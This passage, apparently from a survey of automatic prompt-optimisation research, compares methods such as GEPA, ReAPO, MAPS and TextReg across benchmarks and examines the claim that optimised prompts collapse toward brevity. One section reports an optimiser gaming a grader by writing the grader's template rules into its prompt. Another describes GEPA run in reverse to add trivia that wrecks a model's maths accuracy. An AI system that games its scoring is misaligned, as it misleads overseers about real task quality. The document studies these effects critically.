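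GRPO beat GEPA on AIME by nine answers out of 150 (the test went through the 30 problems five times). It might have done better on the other benchmarks with more training, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO learned only from scores, while GEPA's optimiser could read which articles were missing. The experiment is good evidence that optimisers learn more per rollout from written feedback than from scores alone, but it doesn't establish which method would do better with unlimited rollouts.

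GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7, and TextGrad, which passes written criticism backwards through a system's modules, raised it to 59.1. More than two fifths of GEPA's gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38 to 69. Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points without any changes.

### Knowledge from a manual

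In a smaller experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write kernels, short programs for a specialised AMD chip called a neural processor. Each kernel was scored by the share of the chip's vector capacity it used. GPT-4o averaged 4.25%, even with ten attempts per kernel and the compiler's messages. Letting it look up passages in the technical manuals raised this to 16.33%.

For GEPA, the feedback function looked up the manual passages that matched each compiler error and passed them to the optimiser. A single prompt from this search brought GPT-4o to 26.85%, even though the model had no access to the manuals. The prompt supplied knowledge about the chip that GPT-4o evidently lacked or couldn't use. However, the researchers deliberately tuned the prompt on the same kernels they scored, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

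### A single agent in place of the pool

Dumitrescu and colleagues tested the optimiser ReAPO (ReAct Agents for Prompt Optimization) on the calendar assistant. ReAPO is a language model agent with tools for reading and editing the system's prompts, running the evaluation, and looking at scores and traces. It follows the same written instructions for every task instead of using a search algorithm, and it does not use the pool or the small tests.

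The agent first runs the system on the whole training set. It then studies up to 15 of the worst results, compares the target model's reasoning with the expected solution where there is one, and groups the failures by type of mistake. In a system with several modules, it traces each mistake to the prompt most likely to have caused it, whereas GEPA takes the modules in turn. It edits that prompt and reruns the training set, undoing the edit if the score falls by more than noise would explain. Its instructions forbid copying training questions or answers into the prompt.

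Dumitrescu and colleagues ran ReAPO on GEPA's six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini as both optimiser and target. They scored each final prompt five times and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much the average might change if they repeated the test. ReAPO had the highest averages on HoVer, AIME and LiveBench-Math, but on five benchmarks its intervals largely overlapped with GEPA's, so the differences could be noise. GEPA was clearly better on PUPA, scoring 93.0%, or 95.3% with merging, against ReAPO's 91.4%.

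On PUPA, ReAPO also lost progress because it keeps no pool of prompts. Each revision solved some training examples that the previous one had missed but failed on others, and the next revision lost part of the gain. GEPA would have kept both versions. But with GPT-5 as the optimiser, ReAPO overtook GEPA on PUPA (93.1% against 91.1%) and also clearly beat it on AIME and HoVer.

ReAPO was much cheaper, with 4,512 rollouts over the six benchmarks against GEPA's 23,619. Counting the optimiser's own calls, it cost $17.40 against $64.50.

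### Why single runs mislead

Dumitrescu and colleagues warn that results from a single run can change the ranking of methods. For example, in the original experiments, GEPA's prompt for AIME raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 49.3% to 59.3%. When Dumitrescu and colleagues reran the same published prompt, it scored below ReAPO's 50.7%, a gain of less than four points over the seed prompt's 46.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues had also run the 30 problems five times, so repetition alone isn't enough. Thirty problems are very few, and small differences in set-up may have contributed. The new confidence intervals also don't reflect how much a second GEPA or MIPROv2 search might differ from the first, because Dumitrescu and colleagues used the published prompts without repeating the searches.

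Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large a validation gain luck alone can produce. If none of $k$ candidate prompts is really better than the seed, the best of them will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation tasks and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between a candidate's score and the seed's. In one of their GEPA runs on HotpotQA, with nine candidates, 100 tasks and $\sigma = 0.181$, this comes to 3.8 points. The best candidate had gained 1.3, and on 500 new questions it did slightly worse than the seed. On a set of competition maths problems, the formula gives 3.4 points and the best of three candidates gained 6.0. That gain held up on new problems.

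Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the gain from chance takes four times as many tasks. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found the same problem in a pool of 36 prompts for classifying online comments. The best prompt gained 0.019 over the seed, but chance alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of 0.027.

### A model rewriting its own prompts

Dumitrescu and colleagues also ran both methods with the same Qwen3.5 model in both roles, first the 9B version and then the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

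| Model in both roles | Benchmark | Seed prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | HotpotQA | 60.2 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HoVer | 36.9 | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AIME | 63.0 | 60.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LiveBench-Math | 63.2 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | HotpotQA | 60.2 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | HoVer | 45.4 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | AIME | 78.7 | 76.0 | 82.7 |

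The smaller model's gain of 20 points on HoVer can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

GEPA gained nothing on AIME with either model. ReAPO gained 9 points with the smaller model, which is fewer than three extra problems out of 30, and its confidence interval (66.0 to 76.0) just overlaps the seed prompt's (59.7 to 66.3). ReAPO's result with the larger model is a little firmer, since the two intervals don't overlap.

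With prompts that ReAPO had tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen3.5-9B scored 68.9% on HotpotQA, 53.5% on HoVer, 65.0% on AIME and 71.4% on LiveBench-Math. Its own prompts did better on HoVer and AIME and about as well on the other two. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt had beaten ReAPO's on GPT-4.1 Mini, but with the same prompts on Qwen3.5-9B, ReAPO's scored 95.9% and GEPA's 90.5%. GPT-4.1 Mini often broke the strict privacy rule in ReAPO's prompt, while Qwen followed it.

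### Strong reasoning models gain less

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that prompt optimisation often does not improve the performance of a strong reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They tested the optimised prompts and the unoptimised one on the same day, because a model's score can drift from day to day even with the same prompt. Their main model was qwen3.8-flash. The tasks were financial analysis, extracting information from contracts, and maths, plus five public benchmarks.

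They tried four families of optimiser. The first searches over prompts assembled from fixed parts, such as a role, constraints and an output format. The second does the same but favours changes that suit the model's known strengths and weaknesses. The third is GEPA. The fourth, ESPO, chooses among rewritten prompts by repeatedly resampling their scores. None of the four produced a statistically significant gain on qwen3.8-flash. On financial analysis, GEPA gained 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for an unchanged prompt varied by 0.007 within a day.

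Optimisation sometimes lowered scores. When the search over fixed parts started from rules meant to suit the model, three runs on financial analysis ended near 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the original prompt.

Yang and Li explain the lack of gains by looking at why models fail. A model may lack the necessary knowledge, run out of room for its output, misread the instructions, or give its answer in the wrong format. They conclude that a better prompt can fix only the last two problems.

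They tested the other two causes directly. When they limited the output to 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the score fell to 0.15 and no optimiser could raise it. To test missing knowledge, they used 90 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, and every method got two or three answers right out of 30. GEPA had written rules about chemical notation and physics into its prompt, but they didn't help on new questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt.

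The conclusion about knowledge seems too broad. Exam questions draw on unrelated facts, so a rule that GEPA learns from one question will rarely apply to the next. A prompt was better suited to the kernel experiment, because the same facts about one chip matter for every kernel, and the feedback supplied them from a manual. A prompt can supply missing knowledge if the optimiser has a source for it and many of the tasks need it.

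The lack of measured gains doesn't rule out small improvements either. On their own three tasks, Yang and Li tested on only 20 examples by default, so a modest gain could easily go unnoticed. Some tasks also left almost no room to improve, because qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 problems in their AIME set and scored 0.977 on contracts with the original prompt.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* tested six optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2, on chess puzzles. None raised GPT-5.6's average accuracy, but Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved enough to overtake two models that had started ahead of it.

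Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser. On HotpotQA, the one-line seed prompt already scored above 0.81 with both models, and GEPA did not improve on it. For Qwen, it returned the seed unchanged. This version of the benchmark gives the model all the necessary paragraphs, so the model does not have to write search queries. That probably explains much of the difference from the results of Agrawal and colleagues, who gained 20 to 31 points on their retrieval system.

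On 250 competition maths problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Both gains are statistically significant, though each comes from one search. DeepSeek's prompt required it to give only the boxed answer and to use exact values instead of decimals. The share of its responses with a readable boxed answer rose by 3.6 points, which could account for more than half of its gain. This fits Yang and Li's view that prompts mainly fix format errors. Qwen's improvement looks more like better problem solving, since most of it came from intermediate algebra, where its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 92.3% on 52 problems.

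Optimised prompts can cause format errors too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA, and exact matches with the correct answer rose by 21 to 34 points. The new prompts also made the model reason before it wrote the required JSON object. With a limit of 200 tokens, between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses were cut off before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 eliminated these cut-offs, so the fault was easy to fix once noticed, but the optimisers' score did not reflect it.

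### The exception on gpt-6

Yang and Li did find one large gain. On financial analysis with OpenAI's gpt-6, GEPA found a much better prompt, while ESPO found nothing better than the original. They report the gain as 0.14, but the two scores they compare, 0.7039 for the original prompt and 0.8914 for GEPA's, differ by about 0.19. The 0.14 figure matches a later run of the optimised prompt, which scored 0.8441.

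Part of the gain came from fitting the prompt to the grading rules. The optimiser inferred some of what the grader was checking from separate scores for different aspects of each answer. It then added a section of style rules to the prompt, with the two permitted summary templates and the exact names for the metrics. When Yang and Li deleted this section, the score fell from 0.8441 to 0.8092. They attribute this 0.035 to gaming the grader and the remaining 0.105 of the gain to better instructions about the task, such as the order of the calculations.

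These figures make the division look more certain than it is. The optimised prompt scored 0.8914 in one run and 0.8441 in another, and this difference of 0.047 is larger than the effect of deleting the style rules. Better instructions still seem to account for most of the gain, because the accuracy part of the score rose from 0.41 to 0.62 even without those rules.

Whether the style rules count as gaming depends on whether the grader reflects what the company's reports need. If the reports need those two templates, the optimiser has discovered a useful fact about its environment from feedback alone. If the templates exist only in the grading program, the prompt has improved the score without improving the reports. The optimiser can't distinguish these cases, so a person has to read the prompt and decide.

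### Models trained to write prompts

GEPA and ReAPO use general-purpose models as optimisers. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, instead trained Qwen3.5-9B for the job. The trained model reads ten traces of a separate target model's attempts, each with the question, the response and whether the response was correct, and writes one prompt for the target model to use on every question. The reward in its GRPO training was the target model's accuracy with that prompt.

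Before training, they removed the questions whose results didn't depend much on the prompt, up to half of the training data for some benchmarks. Training then produced 12,800 prompts per benchmark. Testing each prompt on its ten questions takes up to 128,000 runs of the target model, far more than a GEPA search needs.

The prompts were written for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the model averaged 51.6% with the trained writer's prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the scores were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2% respectively. The trained writer also beat GEPA and TextGrad on both benchmarks, although those methods used GPT-5.6 as the optimiser and chose their best prompt on a validation set. On PlanBench, where the model plans how to stack blocks, the trained writer's prompts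 scored 46.6%, behind Claude Opus 5 (58.1%), TextGrad (51.5%) and GEPA (50.8%).

Singhal and colleagues had trained a separate writer for each of those benchmarks, so they also tested all three on JustLogic, a deductive reasoning test that none had seen in training. The plain question scored 48.4%, the three trained writers 53.0% to 54.4%, GPT-5.6 59.6%, and GEPA 65.5%. GEPA, which could try its prompts on JustLogic, did much better than the writers trained on other tasks, though it also used the stronger model.

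The trained writer was good at revising other models' prompts. On Enigmata, it improved ten prompts from its untrained version by 9.6 points, while GPT-5.6 improved them by 2.8. When the trained writer, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 revised their own prompts, each gained less than 3 points on every benchmark. They had apparently put most of what they could learn from ten traces into the first prompt. Singhal and colleagues print one of the trained writer's prompts, for BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It tells the model not to guess, to show every step of a calculation and to check its answer, and contains no facts about the tasks.

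## What optimised prompts contain: length, wording and knowledge

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the name "brevity bias" to "the tendency of optimization to collapse toward short, generic prompts". They argue that it does most harm to agents and in specialised fields, where a model needs to know how its tools work and which mistakes to expect. The paper is better known for ACE, a method that builds a prompt up entry by entry.

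The definition makes claims about both length and content, and either can be true without the other. The warning that book_room returns "ok" when a booking fails is short, but it would help the calendar assistant a lot. PromptAgent's medical exam prompt is about 375 words long but contains almost no medical knowledge. The word "collapse" also implies that prompts get shorter or emptier as the search goes on, and checking this requires comparing early prompts with late ones.

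### Where the claim comes from

Zhang and colleagues cite one study to document the effect. In *The Prompt Alchemist*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write unit tests, small programs that check whether one piece of a larger program works correctly. They scored the tests by line coverage, the share of the code's lines that the passing tests run, and by branch coverage, the share of the alternative paths at decision points that those tests run.

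They first ran existing optimisers on this task and looked at what went wrong. The prompts that OPRO wrote during its search were nearly identical. The four examples in the paper all begin "Create unit tests to", and then ask the model to verify, validate, ensure or confirm that the Java methods work. Turning one OPRO prompt into another took 9.3 edits on average.

The optimised prompts also led to the same errors as the seed prompt. For example, one Java method copies part of a time series and raises an error if the end of the range comes before the start. With each prompt, the model wrote a test that called this method on an empty series but did not handle the resulting error.

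For some methods, every model failed with every prompt, mainly because the models lacked information about the project. One such method belongs to an abstract class, which a Java program can use only through a more specific class derived from it. The model tried to use the abstract class directly. It had not seen the other files, which contained the names of the derived classes.

Gao and colleagues found repetition and missing knowledge but did not measure whether prompts got shorter. The four OPRO prompts are 15 or 16 words long, about as long as three plain prompts from their preliminary test, which have 15 to 17 words. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the near-identical wording and missing detail, but Gao's study does not support the idea that prompts collapse in length.

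The result also covers only one style of optimiser. APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, which creates new prompts by combining and mutating old ones, all work from existing prompts, sometimes with their scores, but none of them reads the failed tests. The result therefore provides little evidence about optimisers that do, such as GEPA.

### MAPS: rules from failures, facts from the code

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy, MAPS, which builds a prompt from a general instruction, a short list of rules and a set of facts about the project.

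MAPS searches for the instruction over five rounds, keeping five prompts at a time. In each round, it scores the prompts, keeps the best three, and asks the model for two different ways to change them. The model then writes one new prompt for each suggestion. Asking for different suggestions seems to produce variety, since MAPS's prompts were 27.0 edits apart on average.

The rules come from failed tests. MAPS groups the failures by error message and picks one group per round. It is meant to favour large groups and errors it has not yet dealt with, although the formula in the paper seems to favour familiar errors, probably by mistake. The model explains what caused the errors and how to avoid such errors, then turns the advice into single sentences that begin "Ensure that". MAPS adds each candidate rule to the best prompt so far, tests the result on a development set of ten bugs, and keeps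 the best rule if it raises coverage. A prompt can gain only one rule per round, so it ends with at most five.

Gao and colleagues kept the rules this short because they expected long prompts to lower performance. They therefore recommend some brevity, although Zhang and colleagues cite their study as evidence against it.

A program scans the code to collect the facts about the project, and the optimiser writes none of them. For each method, the program copies the method and the signatures of its class and the class's other methods. If the class is abstract or private, the program searches the whole project for derived classes. It also looks up any data types defined in the project and copies the code needed to create them.

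The derived classes and data types behind each method differ from method to method, so they aren't part of the fixed prompt. The benchmark, Defects4J, contributes five Java projects with 5,278 methods to test, too many for a fixed prompt to sensibly cover.

In the finished prompts that Gao and colleagues print, the optimiser's own contribution is domain knowledge that holds for any Java project. The prompt for Llama 3.1 instructs the model to write tests that cover edge cases and at least 90% of the code, to import classes and spell their names correctly, and to handle the errors that a method can raise. The prompt for ChatGPT has a similar rule about imports and another about creating objects with the right types of input. The environment knowledge, such as which classes derive from the abstract one, comes from the scan.

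MAPS beat EvoPrompt, the strongest of the earlier optimisers, by 6.19 percentage points in line coverage and 5.03 in branch coverage, averaged over three models. The 147 bugs in the test set included the ten used for development, which may have slightly raised every optimiser's scores. Gao and colleagues then removed parts of MAPS to see what each contributed. The figures are line coverage in per cent, and "ChatGPT" is a version of GPT-3.5.

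| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best seed prompt | 45.56 | 45.93 | 38.70 |
| Seed prompt with project facts | 48.03 | 49.48 | 40.56 |
| MAPS without facts from other files | 44.16 | 45.37 | 42.12 |
| MAPS with a baseline's instruction | 45.59 | 49.68 | 43.81 |
| MAPS without the rules | 46.86 | 49.73 | 43.92 |
| Full MAPS | 53.80 | 50.59 | 45.51 |

Removing the facts that came from other files lowered scores the most on all three models. On ChatGPT and Llama, the optimised instruction and rules without those facts scored slightly below the seed prompt. On Llama, adding the facts to the seed prompt without any optimisation produced about three quarters of the total gain.

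For the other two models, the seed prompt with project facts scored about five or six points below full MAPS. With ChatGPT, adding only the rules or only the new instruction to the facts gave a lower score than the seed prompt with facts, but adding both gave a score nearly six points higher than that prompt. The instruction and the rules may depend on each other, since MAPS tested each rule together with its best instruction.

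### Short compared with what

Zhang and colleagues cite GEPA as an optimiser whose creators present brevity as a strength. Those creators, Agrawal and colleagues, do praise GEPA's prompts for being short, but they are comparing them with prompts full of worked examples.

On HotpotQA, the seed prompt for the module that writes the second search query was one line long. GEPA's final version for GPT-4.1 Mini fills about a page. It explains that the system searches in two stages, that the first search usually finds documents about only one of the things in the question, and that the missing documents are often about something broader or related. It warns against rephrasing the original question and includes cases from the training questions. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the new query should name the region,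 as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

Much of this is knowledge of the environment. The advice about parishes and regions reflects how this search system tends to fail on this set of questions, and it might be useless with a better search engine. The optimiser could learn it because its feedback listed the articles that the system had missed.

MIPROv2's prompt for the same module has only four sentences of instruction, which tell the model to think step by step and write a focused query. Up to four worked examples follow, each with a question, a summary, the reasoning and the resulting query. The example Agrawal and colleagues print is about which Italian football league a player's team belongs to. MIPROv2's instruction is much shorter and more generic than GEPA's, though its full prompt may be longer.

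The GEPA paper gives conflicting figures for how much shorter GEPA's prompts are than MIPROv2's. Agrawal and colleagues write that they are up to 9.2 times shorter. An appendix gives the overall difference as around 33% shorter, or about two thirds as long, but the caption of the accompanying chart gives their size as less than 33% of MIPROv2's. Agrawal and colleagues also observe that the optimisers with higher scores tended to produce shorter prompts. This could simply reflect which optimisers use worked examples, because examples take up most of the space in MIPROv2's prompts.

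Prompt length matters in practice because companies that sell access to models charge for every input token. A long prompt reused across tasks adds to the cost of each one.

GEPA's instructions grew longer as the search went on. For PUPA, the privacy task, the seed prompt was two sentences long and scored 82.26 during the search. The next version on the path to the winning prompt had about 400 words and scored 90.99. The two versions after it scored 94.44 and 94.67, and the winning prompt was about twice as long as the 400-word version. Most of the improvement therefore came in the step from two sentences to 400 words.

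The later versions of the PUPA prompt mostly repeat the same few rules in more detail, such as replacing names with general descriptions and making dates vague. They also pick up details from individual training queries. The winning prompt includes a person's name as an example of something to remove. These details make the prompt longer but add little that the model could use on a new query.

### Prompts that swell

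If optimisation usually made prompts shorter, nobody would need a method to stop them from growing. In *TextReg*, the researchers start from the opposite complaint to Zhang and colleagues. They had seen prompts get longer with each revision and fill up with rules that apply to only a few inputs. They treat this as a form of overfitting and define a measure for it, called representational inefficiency:

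$$I(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \cdot \left(1 - \bar{s}(p)\right)$$

Here $|p|_{\text{tok}}$ is the length of the prompt $p$ in tokens, and $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope measures, from 0 to 1, how relevant the rule is on average to the inputs the prompt might face. In a task about counting objects, a rule to list every item before counting has a wide scope, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a narrow one. Inefficiency is high when a prompt is both long and full of narrow rules, but it is zero for a long prompt made only of rules that always apply.

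This measure can favour deleting a useful warning from the calendar assistant's prompt. Suppose a 40-token prompt contains the advice to check every condition, which always applies, and the warning about book_room, which matters for the 30% of requests that need a room (the numbers are invented). The average scope is 0.65, so the inefficiency is 40 × 0.35 = 14. Deleting the warning reduces it to zero, even though the assistant would then report some failed bookings as successful. The full objective adds the inefficiency, multiplied by a weight, to the error on the training tasks, so a narrow rule can still be worth keeping if it prevents enough errors. Facts about an environment are often narrow in this way, because most tools matter for only some of the tasks.

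The TextReg method never calculates the measure, because it has no direct way to put a number on scope. It works through three steps that use a language model's judgement:

1. The model sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for a particular case, or a matter of style, and drops the patches and the style changes. A record of earlier rules helps it recognise corrections that keep coming up.
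2. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether the rules have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with advice to compress the prompt or to generalise it. Fixing errors still takes priority over this advice.

The researchers optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven objects. They compared TextReg with TextGrad and with REVOLVE, an optimiser that also tracks how the model's responses change between rounds. The table shows how the prompts changed during the search and gives their accuracy on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two small open-weight models.

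| Step | TextGrad tokens | TextGrad accuracy | REVOLVE tokens | REVOLVE accuracy | TextReg tokens | TextReg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 42.0 | 41 | 42.0 | 41 | 42.0 |
| 3 | 246 | 43.0 | 98 | 45.4 | 135 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 264 | 42.3 | 121 | 42.2 | 139 | 48.6 |
| 9 | 289 | 43.2 | 128 | 44.0 | 152 | 48.1 |
| 12 | 351 | 39.8 | 131 | 43.9 | 160 | 47.0 |

This measures prompt length over time directly, which the evidence for the brevity-bias claim does not, and all three prompts grew. TextGrad's final prompt was more than eight times as long as the seed prompt and less accurate. Even with TextReg, which is designed to limit length, the prompt roughly quadrupled.

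Length explains only part of the difference in accuracy. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's at every step after the seed but less accurate. A simple length penalty raised TextGrad's accuracy from 53.3% to 55.5%, averaged over four models and the puzzles with five and seven objects. Letting TextGrad choose among eight rewrites at each step instead, without regard to length, raised it to 57.9%. TextReg, which filters out narrow rules, reached 60.2%.

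Filtering slightly reduced accuracy on familiar tasks. On the three-object puzzles, TextReg's prompts were about two points less accurate than TextGrad's. TextReg's advantage on harder puzzles also shrank with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-32B. With that model, it led TextGrad by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the logical deduction puzzles and by 1.5 points on the others, where every method scored at least 94.9%.

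*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same problem by compressing the prompt partway through the search. Its method, GRACE, gives the optimiser three examples that the target model got right and three that it got wrong. It tells the optimiser to fix the errors while keeping what works, so that it doesn't overreact to the failures. GRACE keeps the new prompt only if it scores better on the validation set. After five rejections in a row, the optimiser rewrites the prompt more simply, merging repeated points and replacing instructions about particular cases with general ones. GRACE continues from this compressed prompt without checking that it scores as well as the old one.

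Shi and colleagues explain that early revisions tend to add general guidance, while later ones add details of particular examples that don't carry over to new ones. In a test on question sorting, optimisers that learn from errors made most of their progress in the first two or three steps, which fits the early plateau in the PromptAgent experiments.

The GRACE experiments covered 11 tasks, most of them also used to test PromptAgent, with DeepSeek-R1 as the optimiser and DeepSeek-V3 as the target. GRACE averaged 94.1 on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where PromptAgent came second with 89.4. It averaged 82.0 on three biomedical tasks, against 77.6 for PromptAgent, and 96.6 on three general language tasks, against 93.9 for ProTeGi. It generated at most 80 prompts per task, compared with about 300 for the other methods.

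GRACE's biomedical lead comes mostly from rating sentence similarity, where it scored 85 to PromptAgent's 75, probably on only 40 sentence pairs. On disease extraction, GRACE tied with ProTeGi, which has no compression step. Shi and colleagues also reported the best test result among the prompts with the highest validation scores, so the figures partly reflect luck. The averages reflect the balanced examples and the rejection rule as well as the compression, so they don't show how much compression contributes.

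Compressing an agent's prompt could be risky. An optimiser told to remove case-specific details might turn the warning about book_room into "check that your actions have succeeded". That is good advice, but the prompt would no longer identify which tool gives false reports.

### Whether length helps

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Answer* that longer prompts tend to bring out better scientific reasoning. They ran a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 on two benchmarks. One is a set of algebra problems that the model must solve by writing computer-checkable proofs in the Lean language, and the other is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

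The final prompts were about twice as long as the first ones. They moved from instructions on what to do to explanations of how to do it, and they gained a good deal of domain knowledge. The algebra prompts added Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored, and warnings about common mistakes in Lean. The science prompts added a technique for counting loops in quantum field theory.

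With DeepSeek, the final prompt scored 100% on algebra and 94.4% on GPQA, compared with 91.7% and 88.9% for GEPA's initial prompt. The published scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions, and the gains would be three algebra problems and two GPQA questions. A short handwritten prompt scored 91.7% on GPQA, one question better than GEPA's longer initial prompt. Pandey and colleagues call their work preliminary. The prompts gained length and new content together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

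The optimised prompts were also less useful for other models. The final algebra prompt raised accuracy from 50.0% to 61.1% on GPT-5.4-mini. But a handwritten prompt with step-by-step advice outperformed the optimised one on algebra with GLM 5, and on both benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Adding words to a prompt can also do a lot of damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt for competition maths kept the original instructions but mixed in remarks about honey, the length of the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, it copied the placeholder from the format instructions instead of giving its answer, apparently because the trivia made it misread those instructions. An ordinary search would reject a prompt this bad,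 but it might accept milder clutter that doesn't lower the score on a small validation set.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied which prompt edits are associated with better or worse results. They collected logs from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA on 11 benchmarks with five models. For each pair of consecutive prompts, they recorded the edits and the change in accuracy. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2.

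A simple comparison of edits would be misleading, because an optimiser may add a reminder when a prompt is doing badly. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the state of the earlier prompt, the model and the benchmark. They then gave more weight to pairs of prompts in which the optimiser did something unlikely. This removes only some of the bias, and they call the results associations.

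The table gives the difference in accuracy gain, in percentage points, between edits with each feature and edits without it. "Sequential" tasks include joining the last letters of several words. "Multi-hop" tasks here are yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and problems about dates.

| Edit | Common sense | Maths | Logic | Sequential | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.9 | −0.9 | +5.1 | +9.7 | −6.0 |
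| Reminders such as "make sure to" | +1.1 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | −1.1 | 0.0 | −8.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. After Gong and Wen corrected for this, only the results for reminders in maths and for requests to be brief in logic remained significant in this table.

The maths result depends heavily on one benchmark. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, edits with reminders did 27.7 points worse than other edits before any adjustment, but on a similar benchmark the gap was only 1.9 points. Accuracy on the maths tasks also started at 97% on average, so edits had more room to lower it than to raise it. Gong and Wen found that room for improvement explained little of the variation across all the tasks, but it could still matter for maths.

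The logic result concerns the length of the model's reasoning rather than the length of the prompt. An instruction to answer concisely shortens the reasoning however long the prompt is, and these puzzles probably need that reasoning.

Gong and Wen conclude that edits that add complexity are associated with worse results in maths and multi-hop reasoning. The results for length alone are weaker and mixed. Longer prompts were associated with better results in logic and sequential tasks, worse results in multi-hop tasks, and almost no difference in maths. None of these associations remained statistically significant after the correction, though the effects for TextGrad and GEPA were in the same directions on sequential and multi-hop tasks, and much smaller.

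Gong and Wen's data also suggest that word count is a poor measure of clutter. They had GPT-4o rate how much redundant or irrelevant information each prompt contained, and used word count as a rough check on that rating. On the sequential tasks, however, edits that added words were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, while edits that added redundant information were associated with a loss of 6.0. The loss remained after the correction. Longer prompts seem to have helped on these tasks when the extra words were useful.

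That could also explain why GEPA's page-long prompt did so well on HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, even though Gong and Wen found that longer prompts went with worse multi-hop results. The extra words in GEPA's prompt described which documents the first search tended to miss. Gong and Wen's yes-or-no questions and date problems involve no search system, so an optimiser had less to learn about the environment and more reason to fill the prompt with reminders.

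## Theory: why a search may favour short and general prompts

Some searches end with a ten-word prompt and others with a page, and even a page may contain only general advice. There are four plausible reasons for short or general results. The meta-prompt may include an instruction to write this way. A short prompt may be safer when the sample of tasks is small. The scores may be too noisy to show the benefit of a fact that few tasks need. Or the optimiser may not know the facts that a more specific prompt would include. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and each fits some methods better than others.

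### The wording of the meta-prompt

Yang and colleagues suggest that an OPRO meta-prompt can include requirements for the new prompt, such as "the instruction should be concise and generally applicable". An optimiser that followed this requirement would write much the kind of prompt that Zhang and colleagues criticise as brevity bias. However, the meta-prompt they print for the maths problems has no such line. The optimiser only has to write a text that differs from the earlier ones and "has a score as high as possible".

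DSPy, the open-source library that includes MIPROv2, gives the optimiser a randomly chosen writing tip with each request for an instruction. One tip is to keep the instruction clear and concise, and another is to make it informative and descriptive. For PromptAgent, Wang and colleagues require new prompts to "solve the current prompt's problems" and to build on the earlier ones. Neither requirement concerns length or facts. Of the four, GEPA's meta-prompt has the only direct request for facts. Agrawal and colleagues tell the optimiser to include them because "a lot of it may not be available to the assistant" later.

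The request for brevity is therefore an option in OPRO and one random tip in MIPROv2, so it can't explain much. Other parts of the set-up probably influenced OPRO's short prompts more. For PaLM 2-L, the program inserted the prompt at the start of the model's own answer, where "Take a deep breath" reads naturally, unlike a page of rules. The same optimiser also wrote prompts to go before the question for text-bison, another Google model. Its best maths prompt for that model had 48 words, though they were all about reading the problem together and giving hints.

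Prompt length also depends partly on which model does the optimising. Yang and colleagues describe the maths prompts by Google's models as concise and those by OpenAI's GPT models as long and detailed. OPRO's prompts could also grow during the search. On a task about funny misspellings of artist and film names, the prompt grew from 10 words at step 1 to 51 at step 38, and training accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. The longer version explains that the joke comes from words that sound alike, and it gives three examples.

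### What a small sample can guarantee

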